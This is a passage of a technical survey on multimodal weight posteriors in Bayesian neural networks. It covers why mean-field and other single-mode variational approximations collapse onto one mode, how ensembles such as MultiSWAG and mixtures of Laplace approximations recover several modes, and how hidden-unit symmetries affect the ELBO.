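# Multimodal posteriors in Bayesian neural networks: why single-mode approximations collapse, and what ensembles such as MultiSWAG recover

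## The weight posterior and the ways of approximating it

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights, whereas Bayesian inference gives every setting a probability according to how well it explains the training data and how plausible it was beforehand. This distribution is called the weight posterior, and the network's prediction is an average over it. The posterior has a great many separate peaks, or modes, and most computationally practical methods of approximating it represent only one of them.

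Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, illustrate the consequence with a small regression problem. They generated 120 noisy points from a random network, arranged in clusters with gaps between them, and fitted a network of the same design, with three hidden layers of ten units. Any well-trained network has to follow the data near the points. In the gaps, no data constrain the curve, so networks that agree at the points can disagree there, and a sensible prediction should have wide uncertainty.

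The reference combined 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally demanding sampler that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. It was compared with a deep ensemble, which averaged the predictions of 50 networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random starts. The ensemble was about as uncertain as the reference in gaps in the data, while a single-peak approximation started from one trained network was extremely overconfident there. Drawing more samples from that approximation barely changed its distance from the reference, whereas the ensemble's distance shrank quickly as more networks were added. The result is a little weaker because each HMC run also started from a network already trained by gradient descent, so the reference and the ensemble found their modes in much the same way.

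### Bayes' rule and the average over weights

Write w for all the weights together and D for the training data. The prior p(w) states which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the data under a network with weights w. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

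The denominator p(D) goes by the name of the evidence. To predict an output y for a new input x, one averages over all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This second integral is the Bayesian model average. Wilson and Izmailov point out that ordinary training approximates it by replacing the posterior with a single point at its highest peak. This approximation is accurate if the posterior is narrow and the predictions hardly vary across it. Large networks usually have a broad posterior across which predictions do vary, because many different weight settings fit the data almost equally well.

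Neither integral has an exact solution for a network of useful size. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to the very large number of weights and to the form of a neural network, which is not suited to exact integration. Integrating numerically over a grid is also impractical. The toy network above has 261 weights and biases, so a grid with ten values for each would have 10^261 points.

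The numerator of Bayes' rule, unlike the denominator, is easy to compute for any single w, so we can compare the heights of two peaks without knowing how much of the total probability lies under either.

The remaining option is to average over a finite set of weight settings, ideally sampled from the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the class of samplers that includes HMC, can draw these samples. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) note in *Variational Inference* that these samplers are exact in the limit of a long run but tend to be slower than methods that approximate the posterior with a nearby distribution. The rest of this section covers these approximating distributions, written q(w).

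### Variational inference and the two directions of KL divergence

Variational inference turns the integration problem into an optimisation problem. One picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q || p) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)],

where E_q means an average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

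As it stands, the formula still contains the unknown evidence. Blei and colleagues show the way round this. Substituting Bayes' rule for p(w | D) brings out log p(D) as a separate term, and rearranging gives

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q || p), where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) || p(w)).

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) can never exceed log p(D), because the KL divergence is never negative. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, any increase in the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO also contains only quantities that can be computed. Its first term is high when q puts its mass on weights that fit the data, and its second term keeps q close to the prior.

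KL divergence is not symmetric, so the fitted approximation depends on which direction is minimised. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates this by fitting a single Gaussian q to a target p made of two equal Gaussian peaks, at μ₁ and μ₂, each with variance σ². Minimising KL(p || q), which averages over the target, puts the fitted mean halfway between the peaks and gives a variance of σ² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4, wide enough to cover both. Minimising KL(q || p) gives two local solutions, one at each peak, because the divergence is large when q has mass where the target has almost none. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved a result of this kind for the widely used mean-field family.

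KL(q || p) is nevertheless the standard choice because its average runs over q, which is easy to sample from, while KL(p || q) needs an average over the posterior, which is what we are trying to approximate. Covering both peaks with one Gaussian might not help much anyway, because its centre can fall on weights that fit the data badly. One compromise is a tighter version of the ELBO that weights several samples at a time. *Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound* (2026) reviews this version and cites substantial evidence that it reduces the tendency to settle on a single mode.

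### Approximations around one mode

The simplest variational family for a network is the mean-field Gaussian, in which each weight has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and is independent of the others. Blundell and colleagues train it by ordinary backpropagation. At each step they draw random noise ε, set each weight to μ + σε, and adjust μ and σ using the gradient. The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one.

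The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and places a Gaussian at its weights, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(w | D) at that point. The more sharply the peak curves, the narrower the Gaussian. The method needs no retraining, and software such as *laplax* (2025) can add it to existing networks. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for large networks people simplify H or apply the method to the last layer only.

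Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time, so each pass gives a different answer, and the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty. It is also usually described as variational inference, with a q that randomly deletes columns of fixed weight matrices, although its training objective is not strictly an ELBO. All the variation comes from switching off parts of one trained solution, so *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) classes it with the methods that stay near one mode.

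As normally used for neural networks, all of these are single-mode approximations. So is SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits late in training. They represent only the local spread of weights around one mode.

An approximation that covers only one mode can still be uncertain in a data gap, so missing the other modes does not by itself explain overconfidence there. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) fitted a network with one hidden layer to a noisy sine wave observed in two separated clusters. The mean-field Gaussian was about as confident in the gap as at the data. They also tested a linearised Laplace approximation, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights. Its uncertainty grew in the gap, as HMC's did, even though it also covered only one mode.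 They repeated the test on real regression data, sorting the examples by one input and holding out the middle third, and on two of the datasets the mean-field approximation failed about as badly as a single trained network.

The difference lies in the correlations between weights. For a curve to vary in the gap and still pass through the points on either side, a change in one weight has to be offset by changes in others, and a distribution with independent weights cannot arrange that. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned the observation into a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. Hold the first-layer weights fixed and let the output weights v_i and the output bias b be independent. Then

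Var[f(x)] = Σ_i Var[v_i] max(0, a_i(x))² + Var[b].

Each a_i(x) is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so each term in the sum is convex, and so is the total. Between two points, a convex function cannot exceed the higher of its values at those points, so uncertainty cannot be higher inside a gap in the data than at both edges. This argument applies to dropout in the hidden layer. The theorem is weaker for the full mean-field Gaussian, whose first-layer weights also vary. On certain line segments, such as those crossing the origin, the variance at a point between the ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends.

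The same authors proved that with two or more hidden layers, a mean-field Gaussian can match any continuous mean and variance function arbitrarily closely, which removes the obstacle in principle. However, they found that training often failed to reach such a solution. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more encouraging example, a mean-field network with three hidden layers that has considerable uncertainty in a gap in the data, though less than HMC gives.

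The theorem does not explain the overconfidence in Wilson and Izmailov's comparison, because their network has three hidden layers. But the approximation they compared with the ensemble covered only one mode and also ignored correlations between weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two omissions.

### Ensembles as mixtures

A deep ensemble can also be written as an approximate posterior. If training run k ends at weights w_k, the ensemble of K networks corresponds to

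q(w) = (1/K) Σ_k δ(w − w_k),

where δ is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability at one place. Putting this q into the Bayesian model average gives (1/K) Σ_k p(y | x, w_k), which is just the average of the members' predictions. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, use this notation and then widen each point into a local distribution q_k around the same trained network. With equal weights this becomes

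q(w) = (1/K) Σ_k q_k(w).

The mixture components q_k can be Laplace approximations or SWAG Gaussians, and a mixture of SWAG Gaussians is called MultiSWAG. The components can also be sets of samples. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes a two-stage method, known as a Bayesian deep ensemble, that trains several networks separately and then starts a sampler from each.

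The equal weights 1/K are a convenience, and the posterior itself has no reason to respect them. A mode's share of the probability depends on the volume under its peak. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, build a mixture of Laplace approximations that takes this into account, with weights

π_k ∝ p(D | w_k) p(w_k) × det(H_k)^(−1/2),

that is, the height of the peak times a measure of its width. They prove that the mixture approaches the true posterior as the posterior concentrates, for instance when the noise in the observations shrinks. The proof assumes a finite number of isolated peaks, each curved in every direction, and their neural-network example has a single hidden layer of two neurons. Nobody should expect the guarantee to carry over unchanged to a network with millions of weights, but the formula does show what an equal mixture leaves out.

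The training procedure determines how often each mode appears in a deep ensemble. Each mode has a basin, the region of weights from which training descends to one low-loss area, and a random start may land in a large basin whose mode holds little posterior probability. The ensemble also represents each mode as a single point, which leaves out the posterior probability around it. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to forecasting the El Niño climate cycle, notes that such an ensemble does not converge to the true posterior however many members it has.

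### Two meanings of collapse, and two kinds of mode

The literature uses "collapse" for two different failures. One is mode collapse, in which an approximate posterior places nearly all its mass on one of several modes. This is likely when the approximating family has only one peak, but it can also happen with a richer family. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) studied Gaussian mixtures fitted to targets that were also Gaussian mixtures, so a perfect fit was possible. The optimisation could still lose modes, either because the means of several components aligned or because the weights of some components shrank to zero.

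The members of an ensemble collapse when they end up with nearly the same function, so that averaging them adds little. Gillis and Trappenberg give the example of BatchEnsemble, an efficient method whose members share one large weight matrix and differ only in small multiplicative adjustments to it. Its members have turned out to make nearly identical predictions.

An ensemble can suffer the second failure even if its members sit on different modes, since two modes may have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer moves the network to another point in weight space without changing its outputs. Wilson and Izmailov stress that such a pair is redundant in the Bayesian model average. The integral adds up predictions, so a duplicate prediction adds no information about where the plausible curves disagree. Functionally distinct modes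 make different predictions, like the networks that disagreed in the gaps of the toy problem, and an approximation that misses such modes leaves out real uncertainty.

### Measures of predictive quality

Four measures recur in the experiments. The first is the log-likelihood on test data, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Higher is better, though many papers report the negative, for which lower is better. A confident mistake greatly lowers the log-likelihood, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

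By Jensen's inequality, the log-likelihood of an averaged prediction is always at least as high as the average log-likelihood of the individual predictions. Suppose one network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1. Their log-likelihoods average −1.20, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 scores −0.69. Scoring higher than its average member therefore does not show that an ensemble resembles the posterior.

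The Brier score is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and its outcome (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), summed over classes and averaged over examples. Lower scores are better. The penalty for each prediction is limited, unlike with the log-likelihood, so a few very bad predictions cannot dominate the score.

Calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with about 80% confidence are right. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Its value depends on the choice of bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn, and a model can have a low calibration error without being useful.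 With ten equally common classes, a model that assigns 10% to every class on every input has a calibration error of zero. It would score poorly on log-likelihood and the Brier score, which depend on how informative the predictions are as well as on their calibration.

The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well a model's uncertainty separates familiar inputs from those unlike the training data, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained to classify animals and vehicles. Each input gets an uncertainty score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Since AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, a model with badly calibrated probabilities can still have a high AUROC.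 The value also depends on which two datasets are compared.

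## Proofs that a single-mode approximation settles on one mode

A one-dimensional example shows why minimising KL(q || p) drops peaks. The target p is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where N(μ, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and the approximation q must be a single Gaussian. The target's density midway between the peaks is about 45 times lower than at either peak.

Suppose q is N(3, 1), which matches the right-hand peak and misses the other. Almost everywhere that q has mass, p is half as high as q, so log q − log p is log 2 and the divergence is about 0.69 nats. If q is instead N(0, 10), which has the same mean and variance as the target, the divergence is about 0.94 nats. This q covers both peaks, but it puts a quarter of its mass between −1 and 1, where the target has only about 2%. Even the best Gaussian centred on zero, which has a variance of about 7.5, has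 a divergence of 0.84 nats, still higher than that of N(3, 1).

The opposite direction, KL(p || q), ranks the two candidates the other way round:

| Approximation q | KL(q \|\| p) | KL(p \|\| q) |
|---|---|---|
| N(3, 1), on one peak | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| N(0, 10), across both | 0.94 | 0.46 |

KL(p || q) averages over the target, and half of the target's mass lies around −3, six standard deviations from the centre of N(3, 1). Among all Gaussians, N(0, 10) minimises KL(p || q), because the minimiser is always the Gaussian with the target's mean and variance.

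Moving the two peaks further apart increases the divergence of a single-mode q that covers both, but the divergence of one that matches a single peak stays at log 2. If there are K equal peaks, all far apart, a q that matches one of them has a divergence of about log K, which is only 6.9 nats for a thousand peaks. The ELBO falls short of its maximum by the same amount. For a network trained on 50,000 examples, 6.9 nats is about 0.00014 nats per example, so q can miss nearly every mode and still have a good ELBO.

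### Independent coordinates and the empty quadrants

In this example, q cannot match both peaks because it is Gaussian. In the theorem of Sheng and colleagues, q must instead have independent coordinates, but each coordinate's distribution can have any shape. In one dimension, this mean-field family includes the two-peaked target, so q does not collapse. The mean-field Gaussian common in neural networks has both restrictions.

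Independence starts to matter in two dimensions, for example when half of the target's mass is in a round cluster at (−m, −m) and half is in one at (m, m), both with unit variance. Each coordinate alone has two equal peaks. An approximation with independent coordinates can copy these peaks, but it then has a quarter of its mass in each quadrant, including the top-left and bottom-right, where the target has almost none. At m = 3, this four-cluster approximation has a divergence of about 6.6 nats, compared with 0.69 for one that covers a single cluster. An approximation with independent coordinates can avoid the empty quadrants only if both coordinates are nearly always positive or both are nearly always negative.

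Sheng and colleagues' definition captures this picture in any number of dimensions. Two components are ε-separated if there are two coordinates, with a threshold on each, such that one component has at least 1 − ε of its mass below both thresholds and the other has at least 1 − ε above both. (Reversing the direction of an axis is allowed.)

The proof for exact separation, ε = 0, is short. Suppose that q has independent coordinates and some mass in each component's region. Then coordinate j is above its threshold with positive probability, and coordinate k is below its threshold with positive probability. Independence means that these probabilities multiply, so

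q(j above, k below) = q(j above) × q(k below) > 0.

The target has no mass in that region, so KL(q || p) is infinite. Any approximation with a finite divergence must therefore lie entirely within one component, and the best of these is also the best approximation to that component alone.

For components that overlap slightly, let c be the smaller of the two masses that q puts in the components' regions. Independence forces at least 2√c(1 − √c) of q's mass outside both regions, where the target has at most ε. This gives a lower limit on the divergence:

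KL(q || p) ≥ 2√c(1 − √c) log(1/ε) − log 2.

A large c therefore makes the divergence too high for q to be the optimum. To state the bound, write D for the lowest divergence that any member of the family achieves, b = log 2 + D, and t = b / log(1/ε). If ε is at most e^(−2b), every optimal mean-field approximation satisfies

c ≤ (1 − t − √(1 − 2t)) / 2.

For the two round clusters, D is at most log 2, because a Gaussian that matches one cluster exactly has at most that divergence. The best Gaussian therefore puts at most 11% of its mass on the neglected cluster at m = 2, 1.8% at m = 3 and 0.6% at m = 4. At m = 1 the clusters overlap too much for the theorem to apply. The bound holds at the optimum, so a better optimiser cannot remove the collapse. The same argument works for mean-field Gaussians if D is the lowest divergence within that smaller family.

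Whether the approximation collapses depends on the components' positions as well as the distance between them. Sheng and colleagues also tried clusters at (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 0), which differ in only one coordinate, and the mean-field approximation recovered both. If two Gaussian clusters differ by the same amount in each of d coordinates, the distance at which the theorem guarantees collapse grows as √d, so the guarantee weakens as d increases.

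The paper extends the bound to K components, any two of which are ε-separated. Nearly all the mass of every optimum still lies in one region, but the required separation increases with K. For equal Gaussian clusters with independent coordinates, the theorem applies once each centre is about six standard deviations from the thresholds with ten clusters, and about 87 with a thousand.

### Which mode survives

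Let w be the share of the target's mass in component P₀, with the rest in P₁, and suppose that the two are exactly separated. As w changes, the optimal approximation does not shift gradually from one component to the other. Sheng and colleagues prove that it jumps at the threshold

w* = 1 / (1 + exp(a₁ − a₀)),

where a₀ and a₁ are the lowest divergences that the mean-field family can achieve from each component alone. Above the threshold the optimum approximates only P₀, and below it only P₁. If both components have independent coordinates, a₀ and a₁ are zero and the threshold is one half. A component with 51% of the mass then gets all of the approximation, and one with 49% gets none.

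The best approximation can also settle on the lighter component. Suppose that P₀ is a two-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, and P₁ is a round Gaussian far away. The best approximation to P₀ with independent coordinates has a divergence of 0.83 nats, which moves the threshold to about 0.70. (Gaussians always overlap, but the effect is negligible at a large distance.) The optimum would therefore settle on P₁ even if P₀ held 69% of the mass, because an approximation with independent coordinates fits P₁ better.

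At the threshold there are at least two optima, one on each component, and which one the optimisation reaches depends on where it starts. Sheng and colleagues observed this with the equal clusters at m = 3, where different initialisations led to different clusters. Two runs on the same data can therefore reach the same ELBO but approximate different modes.

### Rotating the axes

Since the empty quadrants depend on the direction of the axes, Sheng and colleagues propose rotating the axes. After a 45-degree rotation, the centres of the two clusters lie at −√2·m and √2·m along one axis and at zero on the other. The first coordinate has two peaks, the second has one, and they are independent, so a mean-field distribution can match the target exactly. Their method, rotational variational inference, fits the rotation and the mean-field distribution by alternating gradient steps on each. For two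 Gaussians with the same covariance, they prove that an exact match exists whenever the line between the centres is parallel to one of the covariance's principal axes.

They tested the method on two posteriors from mixture models, one with three parameters and simulated data, the other with five parameters and the durations of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. Each posterior has two equal modes, because swapping the labels of the mixture components leaves the posterior unchanged. In five runs on each, the ordinary mean-field fit left essentially no mass on the second mode. The rotated fit gave the smaller mode an average of 27% of the mass for the simulated data and 30% for the geyser, where the correct share is 50%. The experimenters had made the rotated fit considerably easier by locating the two modes beforehand and starting with a rotation that pointed along the line between them.

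The fitting problem is not convex, and the fit can fail even in two dimensions. When the clusters were far apart and had different covariances, the rotated fit collapsed. So did the ordinary mean-field fit and a Langevin sampler, which moves through the distribution by noisy gradient steps.

The remedy is also limited to two components, and Sheng and colleagues leave a general one to future work. A rotation can always line up two centres along one axis, but not three at the corners of a triangle. Once two coordinates each have several peaks, an approximation that treats them as independent again places probability on combinations of peaks where there is no cluster. Rotation would also be difficult in a neural network, because a rotation matrix for a million weights has 10¹² entries.

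### Collapse inside mixture families

Making q a mixture of Gaussians lets it represent several peaks, but the trained mixture may still miss some of them. Morningstar, Vikram and colleagues (2020) found this in *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference with Mixtures*. Their mixtures were distributions over latent variables (hidden quantities that a model infers separately for each input) rather than network weights. In one test, the latent variable z had two coordinates, and the model observed only their absolute values with some noise. Each observation therefore had four explanations, one for each combination of signs. A four-component mixture trained with the ELBO often failed to find all four.

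They blame the low-density regions between the modes. A component moving towards a new mode has to pass through such a region, and the ELBO drops sharply when samples fall there. Let r = p(x, z) / q(z) be the ratio of model to approximation for a sample z. The ELBO averages log r, so a single sample with r = 10⁻⁶ contributes −13.8 before averaging. Their alternative, an importance-weighted objective called SIWAE, averages r over samples from all the components before taking the logarithm. The same poor sample then has almost no effect, provided that others have high ratios, so components can move towards new modes with little penalty.

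With SIWAE, the mixture covered all four modes, and the estimated log evidence rose from −2.024 to −1.505. Morningstar and colleagues also trained digit classifiers on only the central column of pixels from each image. With ten components, SIWAE gave a calibration error of 2%, against 4.5% for an ordinary network and more than 10% for the ELBO-trained mixture. However, the latent space in that test had only two dimensions, and in a further experiment with whole images, SIWAE's advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew. SIWAE therefore seems unlikely to work well for a distribution over millions of weights.

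Explanations of the cause differ somewhat. *Variational Mixtures and Multi-Marginal Flow Matching* (2026) attributes the collapse in those experiments to the trainable mixture weights. Once one component reaches a region of high probability, giving it most of the weight is an easy way to raise the ELBO. If the weights are fixed and equal, the objective favors separating the components, because the entropy of a mixture of A components can exceed their average entropy by up to log A, and the difference reaches log A only when the components do not overlap. In a two-dimensional test, ten Gaussians started from nearly the same point. Fitting them separately to a target with two peaks produced near-duplicates, whereas fitting them jointly with equal weights spread them out. *Efficient Mixture Learning in Black-Box Variational Inference* (2024) also keeps the weights equal, citing the same problem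 with trainable ones.

Components with equal weights cannot vanish, but they can still move to the same place. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* reports collapse even with the weights fixed at their correct values, once the distance between the target's peaks exceeds a critical value. Whether a run collapses then depends on the components' starting positions, and in moderate dimensions restarting with another random seed can be enough to avoid it.

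Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, studied a harder case in 512 dimensions. The target had two Gaussian peaks with 80% and 20% of the mass, and q had two components with equal, fixed weights and trainable widths. Both components moved to the heavier peak. They still converged on the same peak when they started wide enough to overlap both, even if their widths were held at that starting value. In so many dimensions, a random starting position is almost perpendicular to the line between the peaks, so a slight pull towards the heavier peak usually decides where both components go. The repulsion between narrow components is exponentially weak and cannot counteract this pull.

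Annealing did prevent the collapse. It first fits q to a flattened target, proportional to p^β with β well below 1, and then gradually raises β to 1. While the target is flat, repulsion dominates and drives the components in opposite directions, so they are on different sides when the peaks sharpen. β has to rise slowly enough, and a flatter starting target needs a longer schedule. Fogliani and colleagues found the same pattern with normalising flows, which are flexible distributions that transform Gaussian noise through a neural network, and with a five-peaked target. All of their targets were Gaussian mixtures. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also reports poor results from fitting Gaussian mixtures to such targets by minimising KL(q || p). It attributes them to mode collapse, though an approximation in the sampling step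 may have contributed.

Fixing equal weights can also make collapse the optimal solution. Suppose that two distant peaks of the same shape hold shares w and 1 − w of the target p, with w the larger, and that q has two components of equal weight. Placing one component on each peak gives a KL(q || p) of −½ log(4w(1 − w)), while placing both on the larger peak gives −log w. These are equal at w = 0.8. Above that, dropping the smaller peak gives the lower divergence, so even a perfect optimiser would drop it. The 80:20 target in the annealing experiment is right at this boundary, so covering both peaks there did not meaningfully reduce KL(q || p).

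MultiSWAG avoids these difficulties because it fits each Gaussian to a separate training run instead of optimizing a joint objective. It also has no repulsion between the Gaussians, so their diversity depends entirely on where the runs end up.

### Sampling from several known modes

The mixture of Laplace approximations by Egéa and colleagues also avoids the joint objective. An optimiser first finds the modes and a formula then sets the weights, without minimising KL(q || p), a step that could shrink a component or move it elsewhere. Under their assumptions, the distance between the mixture and the posterior falls in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n measures how concentrated the posterior is.

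The mixture then serves as a starting point for exact methods. Importance sampling draws weights from the mixture and corrects each draw by the ratio of the posterior to the mixture. An independent Metropolis–Hastings sampler proposes draws from the mixture and accepts or rejects each one so that the chain converges to the posterior. Both become more efficient as the posterior concentrates, whereas drawing from the prior becomes less efficient, at a rate of n^(−d/2) for d parameters with a single mode, because fewer draws land near the peak.

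Their neural network test used a tiny network with one input, two hidden tanh units and one output, for a total of seven parameters. The data were 100 noisy values generated by a network of the same design. They inferred two, four or all seven parameters and fixed the rest at their true values. The posterior had two modes in the first two cases and eight in the last. With 1,000 draws, the effective sample size (the number of independent posterior draws that would be equally informative) approached 1,000 at the predicted rate as n grew, though it was lower with more parameters.

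Swapping the two units and reversing the signs of the weights into and out of each gives exactly eight equivalent settings, so the eight modes in this test all appear to represent the same function. The test shows that the method can sample correctly from several peaks, but it involves no competing explanations of the data.

The method also requires knowing every relevant mode in advance, and Egéa and colleagues leave the effect of missed modes to further study. The effective sample size is a poor indicator of missed modes. If the mixture has no component near a mode, almost no draws land there, and the other draws can have nearly equal correction ratios, which makes the effective sample size high. For a large network, where nobody can list the modes, a high effective sample size would be weak evidence of good coverage.

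### Applying the theorems to trained networks

Sheng and colleagues did not test a neural network, and their theorem is hard to apply to one. Exact separation never holds, because with a Gaussian prior and the usual likelihoods the weight posterior has some density everywhere. The approximate version requires ε ≤ e^(−2b), where b includes the error from approximating even a single mode with independent weights, which adds up over the network. Suppose a million weights formed 500,000 pairs, each with a correlation of 0.9. At 0.83 nats per pair, b would be about 415,000, and two Gaussian modes would have to be about 1,300 standard deviations from the thresholds for the theorem to apply. Networks may well collapse at much smaller distances, but this proof does not show that they do.

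The simpler argument about log K carries over better. If a posterior has many distant peaks, a Gaussian that fits one of them well loses only the logarithm of that peak's share of the mass, while a Gaussian stretched over several has to put mass on the poor weights in between. This argument compares candidate solutions and assumes that the peaks are isolated. It does not rule out a broad, connected region of good weights that a single approximation could partly cover.

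All these results concern distributions over weights. A network's users care about its predictions, so a lost mode matters to them only if its predictions differ from those of the mode the approximation keeps.

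## Symmetry between hidden units, and which missed modes matter

Almost every mode of a network's weight posterior has copies elsewhere in weight space that compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input, two hidden tanh units and no biases,

f(x) = v₁ tanh(u₁x) + v₂ tanh(u₂x),

with (u₁, v₁) = (1, 2) and (u₂, v₂) = (3, −1). It computes 2 tanh(x) − tanh(3x). Swapping the two units reverses the order of the terms and leaves the function alone, but the weights are now at a different point. The likelihood depends only on the function, and the usual Gaussian prior has the same density at both points, so the posterior has two peaks of identical height and shape.

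The weights in between are usually worse. Halfway between these two copies, both units have u = 2 and v = 0.5, and the network computes tanh(2x). At x = 0.5 it outputs 0.76, whereas both copies output 0.02.

A layer of N hidden units has N! orderings, and each layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply. Wilson and Izmailov's toy regression network has three hidden layers of ten units, so each mode has (10!)³, or about 5 × 10¹⁹, copies. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) puts the number of orderings for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, at about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰.

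Some activation functions add further symmetries. Since tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit leaves the function unchanged, so each layer of N units multiplies the number of equivalent copies by 2^N. The two-unit network therefore has 2! × 2² = 8 copies, the same eight as in the sampling test by Egéa and colleagues. ReLU units have a scaling symmetry instead. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged, so the equivalent weights form a continuous curve.

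A Gaussian prior gives higher density to points on that curve where the weights have a smaller sum of squares. An incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4 have a sum of squares of 17, and rescaling both to 2 lowers it to 8. Laurent and colleagues proved that each trained network has exactly one rescaling with the smallest sum. In their tests on small networks with 392 parameters, none reached this minimum, even though weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, should push training towards it. The scaling symmetry therefore still affects where trained weights end up.

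### The invariance gap

Missing the copies does not harm prediction, because they are redundant in the Bayesian model average. An approximation that accurately covers one copy predicts as well as one that covers them all.

In a 2021 workshop paper, Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues, in *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets*, argue that the copies still harm variational inference, through its objective. Let q₀ be a Gaussian fitted to one copy, let M be the number of copies, and let q_mix be the equal mixture of q₀ and all its reorderings. The ELBO has three parts:

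ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] + E_q[log p(w)] − E_q[log q(w)].

Reordering the units changes neither the likelihood nor the prior, so q₀ and q_mix have the same first two parts. They differ only in the last, the entropy. Since q_mix has the same density at every reordering of w, averaging over q₀ is enough, and

ELBO(q_mix) − ELBO(q₀) = E_q₀[log q₀(w) − log q_mix(w)] = KL(q₀ || q_mix).

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues call this difference the invariance gap in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022). One of the M components of q_mix is q₀, so q_mix is at least q₀/M everywhere, and the gap is at most log M. The gap reaches log M when the copies do not overlap and is zero when they coincide.

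The gap matters because it varies between candidates; a constant gap would lower every candidate's ELBO equally and leave the best one in place. If all the weights return to the prior, every unit has the same distribution, so reordering the units makes no difference and the gap vanishes. Maximising the ELBO of a single Gaussian therefore favours solutions whose units are alike, and the easiest way to make them alike is to return their weights to the prior, ignoring the data.

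In a network with five hidden layers of 32 units, log 32! is 81.6 per layer, so the gap can reach 408 nats. If half the units in each layer switch off by returning to the prior, those 16 are interchangeable. This leaves 32!/16! distinct copies per layer and lowers the maximum gap to 254 nats. With 128 training examples, 408 nats is 3.2 nats per example, whereas missing a thousand peaks adds only 6.9 nats in total.

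By the same arithmetic, the ELBO is a poor guide to whether an approximation misses functionally distinct modes. Suppose the posterior of the toy network with three layers of ten units had ten such modes, equally probable and far apart. A Gaussian on one mode would lose 45 nats by missing that mode's copies, even though they make the same predictions. It would lose only 2.3 more nats by missing the other nine functions, even though it would leave out most of the uncertainty.

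### Breaking the symmetry

Kurle and colleagues tested their explanation on that five-layer network. They drew 128 points between −1 and 1 from a sinc curve (a central peak with ripples on either side), added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and trained a mean-field Gaussian for 200,000 steps. The ordinary network underfitted severely.

Their remedy changes each layer to

h_l = O_l h_{l−1} + W_l f(h_{l−1}) + b_l,

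where h_l holds the layer's values and O_l is a fixed random matrix that carries the previous layer's values forward unchanged by training. Reordering the units would now require reordering O_l as well, and O_l is fixed, so the copies disappear. An earlier proposal forces the biases in each layer into increasing order, but this has little effect when the biases are all close to zero. With the fixed matrices, the network fitted the data well. Its uncertainty away from the data improved but was, in their words, "still not good".

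The comparison consists of plotted curves without scores. A more serious weakness is that skip connections like these also make deep networks easier to train and let the input through even when a layer's learned weights are close to the prior. Either effect, rather than the broken symmetry, could have reduced the underfitting.

Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, keeps the architecture and fixes some of the weights instead. The pattern gives each hidden unit a different set of fixed connections, so no two units are interchangeable. The test used mean-field inference in a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, on a standard dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings:

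| Treatment of the weights | Root-mean-square error | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
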